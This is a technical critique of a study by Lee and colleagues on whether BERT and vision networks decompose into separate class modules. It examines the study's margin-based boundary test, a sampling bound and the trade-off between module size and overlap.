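Lee and colleagues conclude that decompositionality depends on the architecture. They suggest that BERT keeps the information about each class in sparse, separate parts, while vision networks spread it over many shared features. However, BERT met the criterion in only one test. On AG News, BERT decomposed with the same method disagreed with the original model more than twice as often as the criterion allows. DeiT is also a transformer, with attention and MLP layers much like BERT's, so it is odd to attribute the difference to architecture. The two models also differ in the kind of data they process, the number of classes and how they were trained.

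Task difficulty could also explain the results. The test always uses the lowest-margin fifth of inputs, even if the network is confident about most of them. Lee and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the original networks, but BERT models usually classify about 99% of DBPedia-14 and 94% of AG News correctly. At those rates, misclassified inputs could make up at most 5% of the lowest-margin fifth on DBPedia-14, but up to 30% on AG News. The DBPedia-14 test may therefore have contained far fewer inputs that were actually near the decision boundary.

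Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation for AG News. With only four classes, each module has to cover a broader range of texts and may need more neurons. They acknowledge that the two datasets differ in other ways and that only a controlled study could isolate the cause. One such study could merge the 14 DBPedia classes into four and repeat the experiment on the same texts. Testing vision networks on images they classify almost perfectly would help separate the effect of classification difficulty from the effect of using images.

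### From a sample to all inputs

The third theorem is meant to show that the disagreement measured on a sample is close to the true disagreement near the boundary. For 95% confidence, it says that the two differ by at most

√(ln 40 / 2n)

where n is the size of the sample. On DBPedia-14 this correction is 0.0115, which raises the disagreement from 0.052 to 0.064, still below the limit.

The theorem defines n as the size of the whole sample, but n should count only the low-margin inputs, because the measurement averages over those. The experiments seem to use the correct n. The reported corrections, 0.0115 for DBPedia-14 and 0.0348 for AG News, correspond to about 14,000 and 1,520 inputs, a fifth of the standard test sets of 70,000 and 7,600.

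A more serious problem is that the theorem treats a small margin as a small distance to the boundary. Its true disagreement is defined over inputs within a certain distance of the boundary, but the measured disagreement is computed over inputs with a small margin. These can be different inputs, and a larger sample would not fix that. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) approximates the distance by dividing the margin by the size of its gradient, which measures how quickly the margin changes with the input. If two images have a margin of 1 but gradients of size 0.5 and 5, the first is about 2 units from the boundary and the second about 0.2.

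A large margin guarantees some distance from the decision boundary if the logits can change only at a limited rate. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives the minimum distance as the margin divided by twice that limit. But a small margin doesn't guarantee that the boundary is near. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if margins and distances rank inputs in the same order, and tests this with a rank correlation. Lee and colleagues don't report such a test.

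This problem affects the theorem more than the comparison of modules. Removing neurons changes the logits, not the pixels, so the margin may predict which answers will change better than distance does. Defining the boundary region by margin from the start would avoid the substitution. The correction would then only need to cover sampling error, provided the inputs for the final check were not used to learn the masks. The published algorithm uses the same dataset for both steps, though the experiments may have used separate data.

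### What failure on images rules out

A pass proves that suitable modules exist, because the search has found them, but a failure doesn't prove that none exist. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of units removed, the type of mask and its starting values, they found that in the vision networks better agreement always came with more overlap. Part of this trade-off is arithmetic. Modules that keep 70% of the neurons instead of 50% will probably agree with the network more often, but the overlap expected by chance also rises from 0.33 to 0.54, which is above the limit.

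The vision networks might also have failed because they have too few spare units, rather than because their classes are entangled. ResNet-34 and DeiT-small may be unable to lose half their channels or neurons without changing many close calls, even if one well-chosen mask serves all ten classes. Learning a single mask for the whole task, with the same number of units, would distinguish the two explanations. If the shared mask also disagreed on more than 10% of close calls, the failure would be little evidence about whether classes have separate neurons.

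The result counts against the strong claim that, in any well-trained vision network, it is easy to find half-size class modules that preserve the network's decisions on low-margin images. It is compatible with the small class circuits in DeiT-III, because a circuit that disagrees with its network on 10% of images could disagree on half of the lowest-margin fifth if all the disagreements fell there. Classes could also be separate along directions that combine many neurons, which a search over single neurons would miss.

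Lee and colleagues did not test any networks trained to be modular. They propose "decomposition-aware training" as future work, and one of their suggestions, a penalty on neurons that are active for several classes, resembles what MwT and NeMo already do. NeMo's CIFAR-10 modules keep about 8% of a ViT's neurons and have an average overlap of 0.081, so they would probably meet the limits on size and overlap easily. Whether they passed would then depend on inputs near the decision boundary. Testing this would require comparing the modules with the modular network they came from, before fine-tuning changes their weights.
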